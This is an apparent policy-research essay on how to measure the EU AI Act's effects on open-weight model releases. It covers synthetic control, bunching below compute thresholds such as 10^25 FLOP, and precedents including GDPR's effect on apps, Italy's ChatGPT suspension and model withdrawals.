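| July and August 2025, guidance appears and model duties begin | Developers had a year's notice of the duties, but not of the details | US plan to encourage open weights; OpenAI's gpt-oss |
| August 2026, fines become possible | The duties had applied for a year | Amendments to the Act; NVIDIA's deal to buy Hugging Face |

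April 2021 is the worst date to choose for studying open weights, even though it comes before most anticipation of the rules. The Commission's original proposal, published that month, contained no specific duties for general-purpose models, so developers had no such duties to react to.

Summer 2025 is the best choice for studying licences. The Commission published its reading of the open-source exemption that July, and until then developers could only guess which licences it would accept. However, it also published the template for training-data summaries that month, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that the final code of practice came out in July too. These three documents and a legal deadline all fell within a few weeks, so nobody can separate their effects.

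The introduction of fines in August 2026 is a narrow, well-defined event, but a study of it can measure only what the threat of fines added to duties that already existed. Only four months of data are available so far, and a large developer may have released just one or two major models in that time.

The surge in Chinese releases affects comparisons around almost every date. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) report in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that the surge began after 2022. In 2024, Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models in the Qwen 2.5 family alone. Moonshot and Zhipu moved from mixed strategies to more open ones.

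This surge could distort a comparison between Europe and the rest of the world. Suppose, in an invented case, that European developers go from 20 releases to 22, American ones from 40 to 44, and Chinese ones from 40 to 80. European releases grew by 10% and all others by 55%, so the law seems to have cut European releases by 29%. Without China, the estimated effect is zero. Leaving out China is probably right, but it doesn't remove all of China's influence, since American companies may publish more models to compete with Chinese ones, or stop publishing because they can no longer win.

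### Estimates from a handful of developers

Even with a perfect comparison group, a study would have too little data. The estimated 17% reduction in the first example was based on 40, 30, 50 and 45 releases. If every release were an independent random event, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of about 55% to a rise of about 55%. With twelve times as many releases in the same proportions, the interval would just exclude zero.

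Treating releases as independent understates the uncertainty. The 66 models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, for example, reflect closer to one decision than 66. Researchers should normally group the data by developer when calculating standard errors, but the standard methods work well only with many developers in both the regulated and unregulated groups. Roth and colleagues recommend grouping at the level at which exposure to the policy was independently assigned. The EU adopted one law for all its members, so a comparison of European and other developers arguably has only one exposed unit, however many European companies it includes.

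One company can also produce the entire result. Suppose one exposed developer accounts for 12 of the 40 earlier releases and 4 of the 30 later ones. Without it, the exposed group's releases fall from 28 to 26, a smaller proportional fall than in the other group, and the estimated effect changes from a 17% reduction to a 3% increase. That developer may have reacted to the law, or it may have released fewer models for unrelated reasons. Researchers should always repeat the calculation with each large developer left out, and read the statements of any developer whose removal changes the answer.

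This matters especially in Europe, because open models come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese laboratories, according to the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026). Comparing just two countries doesn't help, because many things besides regulation could make their trends differ. This limits Ion (2025), which uses difference-in-differences to compare business adoption of AI in France and the UK.

### When a synthetic control helps

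A synthetic control suits cases with one large exposed unit and no single good match for it. The researcher builds a comparison from a weighted average of other countries or developers, known as donors. The weights are zero or positive, add up to one, and make the average follow the exposed unit as closely as possible before the event. The estimated effect in period t is then:

effectₜ = Y(exposed)ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ

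where wⱼ is the weight on donor j.

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) applies this method to European patent applications in core AI technologies, with the April 2021 proposal as the event. The synthetic EU is about 50% United States, 22% United Kingdom, 19% South Korea and 10% Switzerland, and it matched the real EU reasonably well before the proposal. Afterwards, the real EU's outcome was 3.8 percentage points higher than the synthetic EU's.

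To judge whether this could be chance, they repeated the analysis for each of the 11 donors as if it had proposed the law. The EU's result ranked seventh of the 12, near the middle, for a p-value of 7/12, or 0.583. With only 12 units, the lowest possible p-value was 1/12, or 0.083, so the test could not have met the usual 5% standard.

Tomić and Dragičević's data also contain only one year after the proposal. A simpler comparison in the same paper shows how much the result depends on the choice of comparison group. European AI patents grew by 98% between 2016–2020 and 2021, faster than in the United States (79%) but slightly slower than in the rest of the world (102%). Tomić and Dragičević attribute Europe's lead over the US to regulation combined with industrial policy, such as the €43 billion Chips Act, but one year of data is not enough to credit either.

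The same paper shows that a synthetic control fails when the treated unit lies outside the range of its donors, because a weighted average of the donors can't reproduce it. For green technology, the best match was the United States alone, and it fitted badly because the EU was already far ahead of every donor.

For open weights, synthetic control could help test, for example, whether Mistral published less after August 2025 than a weighted blend of similar developers. Mistral began only in 2023, so there is little history to match, and most of the developers that would naturally go into the blend also have duties under the AI Act. Although synthetic control improves the match between groups, it can't remove the rules' spillover effects on the comparison group.

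### The closest studies of open-model activity

Two studies come closest to measuring how open-model developers respond to an event with a known date. Both use data from GitHub, a code-sharing platform, but neither examines a rule on releasing model weights.

Habibi studies whether publishing a strong model stimulates research, using Meta's release of LLaMA to researchers on 24 February 2023. The study compares about 6,400 people who had contributed code to papers on language models with about 4,800 contributors to large projects unrelated to AI. Habibi tracks both groups' weekly activity over 21 weeks and compares each person's activity with their own earlier average. Activity by the language-model researchers dipped in the first week, perhaps because they were trying out LLaMA, and then rose by an estimated 40% to 140%.

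Habibi warns that the data and design don't allow strong causal claims. The language-model researchers were already becoming more active relative to the comparison group before the release, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks later. Allowing for different trends barely changed Habibi's results, and an estimate using only data from before GPT-4's release was smaller but still positive.

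The comparison group remains the main weakness. Habibi rejected other AI researchers as a comparison because LLaMA probably affected them too. Programmers outside AI avoid that problem, but they missed much of the wider excitement about language models in spring 2023. Habibi also identified the exposed group from papers collected in January 2024, so it could include people who began working on language models after LLaMA's release and whose activity would naturally have risen.

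The estimated effect also depends on how the change is measured. Averaging each person's percentage change gives great weight to people who had done very little before. A regression on the raw counts gives 1.133, which appears to be a ratio of rates. If so, total activity rose by only about 13%. The study is reasonable evidence that open releases encourage further work, but we can't use it to predict how much work would be lost if a rule prevented a release.

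Jin and colleagues study four events in American policy towards China: the signing of the CHIPS and Science Act on 9 August 2022, and new or revised controls on exports of advanced chips and related technology on 7 October 2022, 17 October 2023 and 2 December 2024. They measure how often people "fork" a code repository, or copy it to their own account. Around these events, weekly forks of language-model repositories rose by 0.143 per repository in the series associated with China and by 0.012 in the one associated with the United States. Jin and colleagues then use a triple difference, which subtracts the corresponding gap for other repositories from the gap between these two increases.

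The result fits Jin and colleagues' theory that restrictions on chips make open models more attractive in China, though they describe it only as an association. But they infer a developer's country from the time of day, assigning forks up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. If they used GitHub's UTC timestamps unchanged, the Chinese series covers 18 hours a day, including the European working day and the morning on the American east coast. If people forked repositories evenly around the clock, the same percentage rise worldwide would add three times as many forks to the Chinese series. The reported gap is closer to twelve times, so the uneven split probably doesn't explain all of it, but the country labels are too crude for the exact numbers to mean much.

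Other news could also have led developers to fork repositories. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, within five weeks of the last event. Developers who forked repositories that week may have done so out of interest in the model rather than worry about export controls.

If the theory is right, American chip policy is one of the causes of the Chinese surge. A researcher who studies the AI Act using Chinese developers as a comparison group could then mistake the policy's effects for the Act's.

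### What researchers have found about the AI Act

No published study estimates the AI Act's causal effect on releases of model weights or on the activity of open-model developers. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that little is known about how Hugging Face's community is responding. Studies of related outcomes have examined patents and startup formation, and *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026) examines share prices.

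Evidence on investment is also indirect. Tomić and Dragičević compare research and development spending as a share of GDP in 2018–2020 and 2021–2023. This share rose by 4.4% in the EU and 10.5% in the United States. The gap had been widening since 2005 and did not suddenly start widening faster in 2021. These figures cover every industry, so even a large change in spending on open models could go unnoticed.

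The closest evidence on releases is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It compares when the same model became available in different places, so differences between models can't distort the result. Relative to the United States, companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

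To explain the gap between the EU and the UK, GovAI examined the likely reason for each delay or non-release. It tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, above all to data protection law, which is similar in both places but which EU regulators enforced more aggressively. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act, which has no UK equivalent, caused any of them. Delays also became less common over time, and there were none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

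This is some evidence against a large early effect on when Europeans get access to the leading companies' models. But the Act's model duties applied for only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone. The design also suits closed services better than open weights. If a company publishes weights late worldwide, there is no delay in Europe relative to the United States, and the data don't include models that are never announced.

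## Clustering around compute limits and start dates

Researchers can use a sharp legal cut-off to detect a response to a rule even without a good comparison group. If developers change their plans to avoid a duty, unusually many models should fall just on the lighter-regulated side. Economists call this bunching, and the game-theoretic models of openness rules predict it. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, reviews the method, which economists developed to study taxes and later applied to welfare programmes and regulation. The method suits both the AI Act's compute thresholds and its start dates, because a model that crosses one takes on a set of duties at once.

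### Measuring the excess

The bunching estimate is the observed number of models in a band beside the cut-off, minus the number expected without the rule:

B = Σⱼ (nⱼ − n̂ⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the observed number of models in compute range j, n̂ⱼ is the expected number, and the sum covers the ranges in the band. To find the expected numbers, a researcher:

1. sorts models into compute ranges, for instance with each range covering twice the compute of the one below;
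2. sets aside the ranges near the threshold, where developers' responses may have changed the counts;
3. fits a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the remaining ranges;
4. reads the expected numbers for the missing ranges off the curve.

The curve matters because large models are rarer than small ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that a few models use close to the most compute available while many use far less. It is therefore normal for more models to fall just below 10^25 FLOP than just above it.

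In an invented example, 18 models lie just below a threshold where the curve predicts 12. If releases are independent random events (a Poisson distribution), a count with an average of 12 has a standard deviation of √12, or about 3.5. The excess of 6 is only 1.7 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce 18 or more models about 6% of the time. Any error in the curve further weakens the evidence.

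A researcher should also look for a gap above the threshold. Suppose the curve predicts 12 models there too, but only 6 exist because developers shrank the other 6. The excess and the gap together come to 12 models, or about 2.4 standard deviations, which is much stronger evidence than the excess alone. A developer that cancels a model instead of shrinking it adds to the gap but not to the excess.

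Even a clear excess wouldn't show how much training developers gave up. In *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, Blomquist, Newey and colleagues proved for income tax that the amount of bunching doesn't reveal how strongly people respond unless the researcher makes assumptions about how people differ. The six extra models could appear whether their developers each cut training by 5% or by half.

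### Why regression discontinuity fails here

Regression discontinuity is another way to use a cut-off. It compares an outcome, such as documentation quality, in cases just above and just below the cut-off, and attributes any jump to the rule. This assumes the cases on either side are otherwise alike. As *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting* (2024) explains, the assumption fails when people can choose which side they fall on, and researchers then study bunching instead.

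AI developers can choose whether a model will cross a compute threshold, because they allocate computing power before a large training run begins. This is also why the AI Act can require them to notify the Commission before training ends. Suppose that ten developers plan models near a threshold, and the five that dislike writing documentation keep theirs below it. Documentation will then be better above the threshold even if the law didn't improve any of it.

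### What errors in compute estimates do to the test

Few developers publish their training compute, so researchers usually estimate it. In the invented example, half of the estimates are right, a quarter are twice the true figure and a quarter are half of it. The table shows the average result.

| Compute, relative to the threshold | Expected without the rule | True number with the rule | Number according to the estimates |
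|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ to ½ | 12 | 12 | 13.5 |
| ½ to 1 | 12 | 18 | 13.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 12 | 6 | 10.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 12 | 12 | 10.5 |

The excess and the gap both fall from 6 to 1.5. Detecting the response at the usual 5% level would require about ten times as many models.

Real errors can be larger than this. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put the model above the systemic-risk threshold. The method also tends to overestimate the compute of newer models, because better algorithms raise their scores. This could hide clustering below a threshold.

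Judgement calls can also decide which side of a threshold a model is on. Inflection, an AI company, said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which by Epoch AI's estimate would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI recorded 1.0 × 10^25 instead, because it assumed that the model used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor. It also listed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 but gave 3.8 × 10^26 in its table of model capabilities, and California's threshold lies between the two figures.

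Open-weight models are easier to place because anyone can count their parameters, so it is best to run the test on these models first.

### The 10^23 threshold

The European Commission set its indicative threshold for general-purpose models at 10^23 FLOP, a level many models were already near. It based the threshold on eight unnamed models with roughly one billion parameters, six of which used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Some clustering around the threshold would therefore exist even if developers had no legal motive.

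There are enough models here for a statistical test. *Almost half of large-scale models have published, downloadable weights* (Cottier, You and Martemianova, 2024) counts 84 open-weight models above 10^23 FLOP as of June 2024, most of them below 10^24. The main problem is determining which models are above the threshold. In July 2025 The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models above it, open and closed, and another 126 that might be. Nearly 40% of the candidates could therefore be on either side.

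The threshold's history offers a better test than a fitted curve. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's working paper proposed a threshold of 10^22, which the final guidelines raised to 10^23 in July 2025. Developers had little reason to stop just below 10^23 before then, so a researcher could predict the later distribution of models from the earlier one. If models planned after July 2025 also cluster below the abandoned figure of 10^22, something other than the law is probably responsible.

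Any response to the threshold is likely to be small, because an open-weight developer that qualifies for the exemption would avoid only the copyright policy and the training-data summary by staying below 10^23 FLOP, and the Commission can still treat a smaller model as general-purpose. The only direct evidence that anyone uses this threshold is the model card that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found, in which the model's owner cites the threshold to claim that the Act's model duties don't apply. Nothing suggests that the owner trained the model less to make that claim.

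### The 10^25 threshold

Open-weight developers have a much stronger reason than closed developers to stay below 10^25. Any model that crosses it takes on the systemic-risk duties, but an exempt open model also loses its exemption. Bunching should therefore be more pronounced among open models.

In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it couldn't confidently rule out. Most of these models are closed. The table gives Epoch's estimates for some of the largest open-weight models.

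| Open-weight model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 |
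| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 |

Both models above the threshold came out in July 2024, just before the AI Act entered into force, and all the later models are below the threshold. At first sight, this looks like a response to the law.

Most models released since the start of 2025 are too far below the 10^25 threshold to suggest that their developers were avoiding it. Developers trying to train as much as possible without crossing the threshold should finish close to it. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%, so a cautious developer might stop at about 7.7 × 10^24, in case its estimate was 30% too low. Most of these models used little more than half of that. The model nearest the threshold, Llama 3-70B, isn't good evidence of avoidance either, because Meta published a model far above the threshold three months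 later.

Epoch AI's table also has no compute estimates for several strong open-weight models from 2026, including Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. If some of these used more than 10^25 FLOP in training, the apparent ceiling disappears.

### The 10^26 threshold

SB 1047 can't be used for a bunching test because, while the bill was pending, there was no established group of models above 10^26 FLOP in which to look for a gap. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above that level was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, more than four months after the governor vetoed the bill.

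SB 53 uses the same figure, and a test may become possible as models grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028. It is unclear whether many of them will have open weights, since the largest open-weight model in the table above used less than half that much compute.

### Staying below a threshold for technical reasons

Developers want to use less compute regardless of the law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that any fixed threshold will soon be outdated because better training techniques and model designs will let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

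Qwen3-235B-A22B shows how much design can affect training compute. It has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion at a time, which reduces the compute needed to train and run it. If it had used all its parameters on the same training data, training would have taken about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the systemic-risk threshold. Limited access to advanced chips gives Chinese developers another reason to economise on compute.

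Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, has a similar effect. Developers use it to make small models that perform well and cost little to run. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers don't have to count the compute used to train the stronger model.

Popular model sizes can produce clusters too. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If several companies choose that size because customers can run it on their existing hardware, their models will all fall somewhat below 10^25 FLOP.

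The Commission could help distinguish these explanations by moving the threshold, which the Act allows it to do. If it raised the threshold from 10^25 to, say, 3 × 10^25, models that developers had held back for legal reasons should soon appear between the old and new thresholds. Technical progress gives no reason to expect a sudden change at that point.

### Changing the count instead of the training

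A developer may also be able to get below a threshold by counting compute differently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that compute rules rely on developers' own figures. A model that really used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is within the 30% margin of a reported 9.5 × 10^24. The Commission asks for the developer's best judgement, but an outsider would struggle to prove that the developer had chosen a convenient figure. If reported figures clustered below the threshold and independent estimates did not, that would suggest developers were adjusting their counts.

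Developers could also lower a model's official compute total, without changing the model, by publishing the synthetic data they generated to train it. The guidelines require developers to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data for training, including data they discard, but not the compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible.

Splitting the training into stages doesn't keep a provider under the compute limit, because the Commission treats everything the provider does after the start of the main training run as part of the same model. Merging separately trained weights doesn't either, because the compute for all of them counts. An independent company that modifies the model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. No developer is known to have split a run or trimmed its compute to avoid the AI Act.

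### Releases before 2 August 2025

A model already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, so developers had a reason to release models early. The same bunching formula applies, with weeks instead of compute ranges. A rush would produce extra releases in July 2025 and a shortfall in the following weeks.

Some prominent models, however, came out just after the cut-off. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August and GPT-5 on 7 August, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August. Had OpenAI published gpt-oss four days earlier, it would have had two more years to produce the training-data summary that auditors later couldn't find. The cut-off evidently didn't determine OpenAI's schedule. The incentive to release earlier was weak, since the Commission couldn't fine anyone for another year and had invited developers with models in training to discuss how and when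 they would comply.

These examples don't rule out a rush among smaller developers. A proper test would count new general-purpose models each week in the summer of 2025 and compare the pattern with earlier summers.

New versions complicate the test because the Commission counts a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model, so the extra time also covers updates. If Claude Opus 4.1 came from the same main training run as Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, it would have until August 2027 even though it was released after the cut-off. A developer could get the extra time for a whole series by releasing an early version in July. Researchers should look for previews rushed out before the cut-off and check whether developers kept updating old models for unusually long afterwards.

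They also need exact dates. Epoch AI dates Zhipu's GLM-4.5 to 3 August 2025, one day after the cut-off. If the weights were available in the EU two days earlier, GLM-4.5 would qualify for the extra time, and so would GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 if they came from the same training run. For open-weight models, the edit history on Hugging Face or ModelScope can often establish when the weights became available.

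Another cut-off date fell the following summer. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, certain AI systems that generate content had until 2 December 2026 to meet a transparency duty if they were on the market before 2 August 2026. That duty applies to finished systems, not to model weights, but a developer that publishes an image generator along with an application could have rushed both out in July 2026 to gain the extra four months. Those releases would have come just before the Commission's power to fine model providers began.

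## Rules and withdrawals that produced a visible response

Few developers of open-weight models have visibly reacted to the AI Act's thresholds and dates, but other rules have produced much clearer responses. App developers and investors appear to have reacted to Europe's privacy law, and some Italian programmers changed how they worked when ChatGPT became unavailable in their country. A few companies have restricted or deleted published weights, and in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic switch off its two most advanced models. These cases give some idea of how large a response can be and how long it lasts.

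### Mobile apps and the GDPR

The EU's data protection law, GDPR, is a useful precedent for the AI Act. Companies had two years' notice before it applied on 25 May 2018. It covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU, and fines can reach 4% of a company's global revenue.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps fell by about 32% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018. Roughly 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but about 600,000 left around the time the GDPR took effect. The number of new apps fell by 47%.

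Janßen and colleagues discovered apps through Google's suggestions of similar ones, often months after launch. Apps launched near the end of the study had less time to turn up, so a simple count would have exaggerated the fall in new apps, a problem that also affects model catalogues. To avoid this, they compared apps they had found within the same length of time after launch.

The researchers couldn't find a group of developers unaffected by GDPR. In the year after the law applied, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared. In six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%. A difference-in-differences estimate would therefore have shown little or no effect. Either the law affected developers everywhere, or the apps disappeared for some other reason.

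Janßen and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location or contacts, were more likely to leave. Within a quarter, 29.7% of them had gone, compared with 15.6% of other apps. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

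*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022) argues that Google removed many of the apps itself because they were outdated or broke its privacy rules. Google's store lost about 117,000 apps on a single day in late March 2018, which looks more like one company's decision than thousands of separate ones. The total number of apps in Apple's store barely changed that spring. Removals by Google could also explain why apps with sensitive permissions left faster, since Google was targeting apps that collected personal data without a privacy policy.

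But the critique has a weakness too, because it uses the drop in apps to date the removals that it says caused the drop. Google had announced its privacy purge in early 2017, and the critique dates the actual removals to 2018 because the number of apps fell then. Only Google's removal records could show how many developers left by choice.

The evidence on new apps is stronger because launches also fell by about half in Apple's store. However, Apple had begun rejecting many template-built apps in 2017, so GDPR may not explain the whole drop there either.

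Privacy did not necessarily improve when the number of apps fell. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found about as many tracking companies in the average Play Store app in 2020 as in 2017. Janßen and colleagues did find that the share of new apps requesting sensitive permissions fell from roughly 50% to 44%, but part of that decline continued an earlier trend.

The most useful finding for open weights is that losing existing apps had very different consequences from losing new ones. The apps that left around the deadline had only about 3% of the market. But the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the law also discouraged some that would have become popular. Launches began to fall before the law applied, while departures peaked around the deadline.

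If AI developers respond as app developers did to GDPR, many could delete old, little-used models around August 2027, when the AI Act's duties reach models released before August 2025. The number of models in a catalogue would fall sharply, but use might hardly change. Any loss of new releases would matter more and start earlier. The size of the app response doesn't apply to models, though, because GDPR threatened many apps' advertising income, whereas most AI developers earn nothing directly from downloads of their weights. Large models also cost far more to train than most apps cost to build, so their developers probably have a better idea of which will succeed.

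### Investors, websites and fading responses

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture capital deals for technology start-ups in the EU and the United States. After GDPR began to apply in 2018, the number of EU deals fell by 26% relative to the US. Between the law's adoption in 2016 and that date, the effect was much smaller, so investors seem to have anticipated the law less than app developers did. If GDPR moved some investment from the EU to the US, the estimate would overstate the law's effect on EU deals.

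A follow-up paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% relative to US ventures. Deals by EU investors fell by 13%, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. American investors also became more likely to join deals led by Europeans. A revised version by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), which followed established investors, again found fewer Americans leading deals or investing alone.

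A similar retreat could reduce open releases in Europe, where start-ups such as Mistral depend on outside money. But very few European companies train large open models, so one big funding round could determine the result.

*Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviews many studies of GDPR and shows that its early effects were a poor guide to later ones. In May 2018, websites reduced the number of outside technology vendors they used, but the number returned to its earlier level within a few months. Regulators did not fine that industry until the end of 2020. By contrast, European companies' data storage on Microsoft's cloud fell further over time, and in the second year it was 26% lower relative to American companies. A study of the AI Act that stopped in December 2026 could make a temporary response look permanent, or miss a slow one.

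Johnson also reports that foreign companies serving Europeans sometimes complied more fully than European ones, possibly because GDPR fines depend on global revenue. The AI Act's fines also depend on global revenue. If large American developers respond more strongly than small European ones, a comparison that treats the Americans as unaffected could show an effect in the wrong direction.

Some GDPR studies compare companies with different exposure to the law, such as the share of their output sold in the EU, instead of looking for an unaffected group. Researchers could do the same for open weights by ranking developers according to the European share of their downloads before the AI Act's duties began. The required documentation costs about the same whatever that share is, so developers with few European users have the strongest reason to exclude Europe. If those developers added the most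 territorial restrictions to their licences after the duties began, that would be good evidence of a response. The ranking would require the country data in Hugging Face's logs.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that it was blocking ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The service became unavailable the next day and returned in late April, after OpenAI had responded to the authority's concerns. Italian programmers had no time to prepare, and programmers in neighbouring countries kept access, so the effects of the suspension are much easier to isolate than those of GDPR.

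Researchers have nonetheless reached very different results from it, all using public activity on GitHub.

| Study | GitHub users | Period after the ban | Main result for Italian users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | About 8,200 | Two working days | About 50% less likely to release software, among those listing an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | More than 36,000 | Four working days | No significant change in overall output |
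| *Beyond Code* | 88,022 | The four-week ban and four weeks afterwards | Productivity 6.4% lower during the ban |

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared Italian users with Austrian and French users. A "release" here is a packaged version of software that others can install. About 2.4% of users who listed an organisation made a release on a given day, and the ban reduced this by an estimated 1.2 percentage points, or about half (95% confidence interval about 9% to 91%). Other measures of these users' output showed no significant change, and no measure changed significantly for users who listed no organisation. The drop in releases was no longer detectable by the third working day.

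*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) is a larger study that replaced that paper and added Spain to the comparison group. Italians became about a third less likely to close an issue (resolve a reported bug or request), but less experienced users became roughly 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT may have been slowing these users down with its mistakes or distracting them. The 50% drop shouldn't be used as the main estimate of this ban's effect.

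*Beyond Code* found a lasting loss partly because it used a different measure. Its productivity score combines new repositories, changes to code and proposed changes, and covers the whole ban instead of the first few days. The longer period suits software projects, which take weeks, but it also leaves more time for unrelated events to affect one country.

Some Italians evaded the block. On the first working day, an index of Google searches for VPNs, which let users appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale, then fell back over the next three days. The number of people using a harder-to-block version of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9%. These figures cover the whole country, so they don't measure how many programmers in the sample got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky argue in their later paper that evasion makes their estimates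 a lower bound on the effect of losing ChatGPT. But a short drop in output could also reflect the hours people spent looking for a way around the block, which is separate from the effect of losing ChatGPT.

A programmer who ran an open-weight model on their own computer would have needed no workaround. In January 2025 the same Italian authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model weights from Hugging Face. Researchers could check whether Italian downloads rose relative to French ones after the order. They would have to allow for the huge international interest in DeepSeek's R1 model, released less than two weeks earlier.

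### Licences that exclude Europe and platforms that delete models

Companies have occasionally restricted weights too. Meta offered the two text-only Llama 3.2 models worldwide in September 2024, but its terms for the two models that also interpret images gave no rights to individuals living in the EU or companies based there. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had the same restriction on all its models, which all interpret images.

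In July 2024, Meta announced that it would withhold such models from the EU, blaming unpredictable European regulation. Its main complaint was about training on Europeans' data under GDPR, although it still planned to offer the models in the UK, which has nearly the same privacy law. The AI Act entered into force two weeks later, so a researcher who looked only at the dates could easily attribute Meta's decision to that law instead. Meta's explanation is consistent with GovAI's finding that data protection caused most of the delays it studied.

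The exclusion mainly restricted European developers, since Europeans could still use products that other companies built with the image models. Other people also republished the weights on Hugging Face without the access controls on Meta's own pages, so Europeans could download them there, although the copies came with no legal permission to use them.

Meta released two text models and two image models as part of Llama 3.2 on the same day, but excluded Europeans only from the image models. The text models could therefore serve as a comparison group, though nobody seems to have used them that way. If Europeans made up 20% of downloads of the text models and 5% of downloads of the image models, the restriction would probably explain most of the gap. A researcher would need to include unofficial copies and check that Europeans were normally as interested in image models as in text models.

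A model with a territorial clause in its terms can still fall under the AI Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company builds the model into a product sold there, that company takes on the duties of the model's provider. Meta's terms allow products built with its models to serve Europeans, so it is doubtful that they clearly exclude the EU market.

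Deletions and platform blocks have had a variety of causes.

| Case | Date | Reason given | Availability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft researchers withdrew WizardLM-2 | April 2024 | They had skipped a required toxicity test | Users had already saved the weights and uploaded them again |
| Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face | August 2024 | None | Others kept a copy on the same platform |
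| Civitai, an image-model platform, banned models that imitate real people | May 2025 | New laws and demands from payment companies | Users moved thousands to Hugging Face |
| Civitai blocked visitors from the UK | July 2025 | The UK's Online Safety Act | The site stayed open to other countries |

Only Civitai's UK block is clearly a response to one law. Civitai imposed it the day before the Online Safety Act's main child-safety duties began, and said it lacked the resources to comply. The WizardLM-2 withdrawal followed an internal Microsoft rule, and it shows how little time a developer has to correct a mistake. The researchers withdrew the model within about a day, but its Apache 2.0 licence had already allowed anyone to copy and redistribute it.

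The ban on models of real people is the most relevant to harm. These models are small adaptations that make an image generator produce a particular person's likeness, and people had used many of them to make sexual images without consent. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Someone who checked only Civitai's catalogue would have concluded that the ban worked almost perfectly. The move to Hugging Face may still have made the models harder to find, which could reduce casual misuse, but nobody can tell whether it did from the number of files alone.

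Deleted weights probably survive less often than these examples suggest. The examples are well known because many people wanted the models, and those people had a reason to save copies. A model with twelve downloads may be gone for good once its developer deletes it. The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 2, whose developer mentioned the AI Act, would be a good addition to a wider sample.

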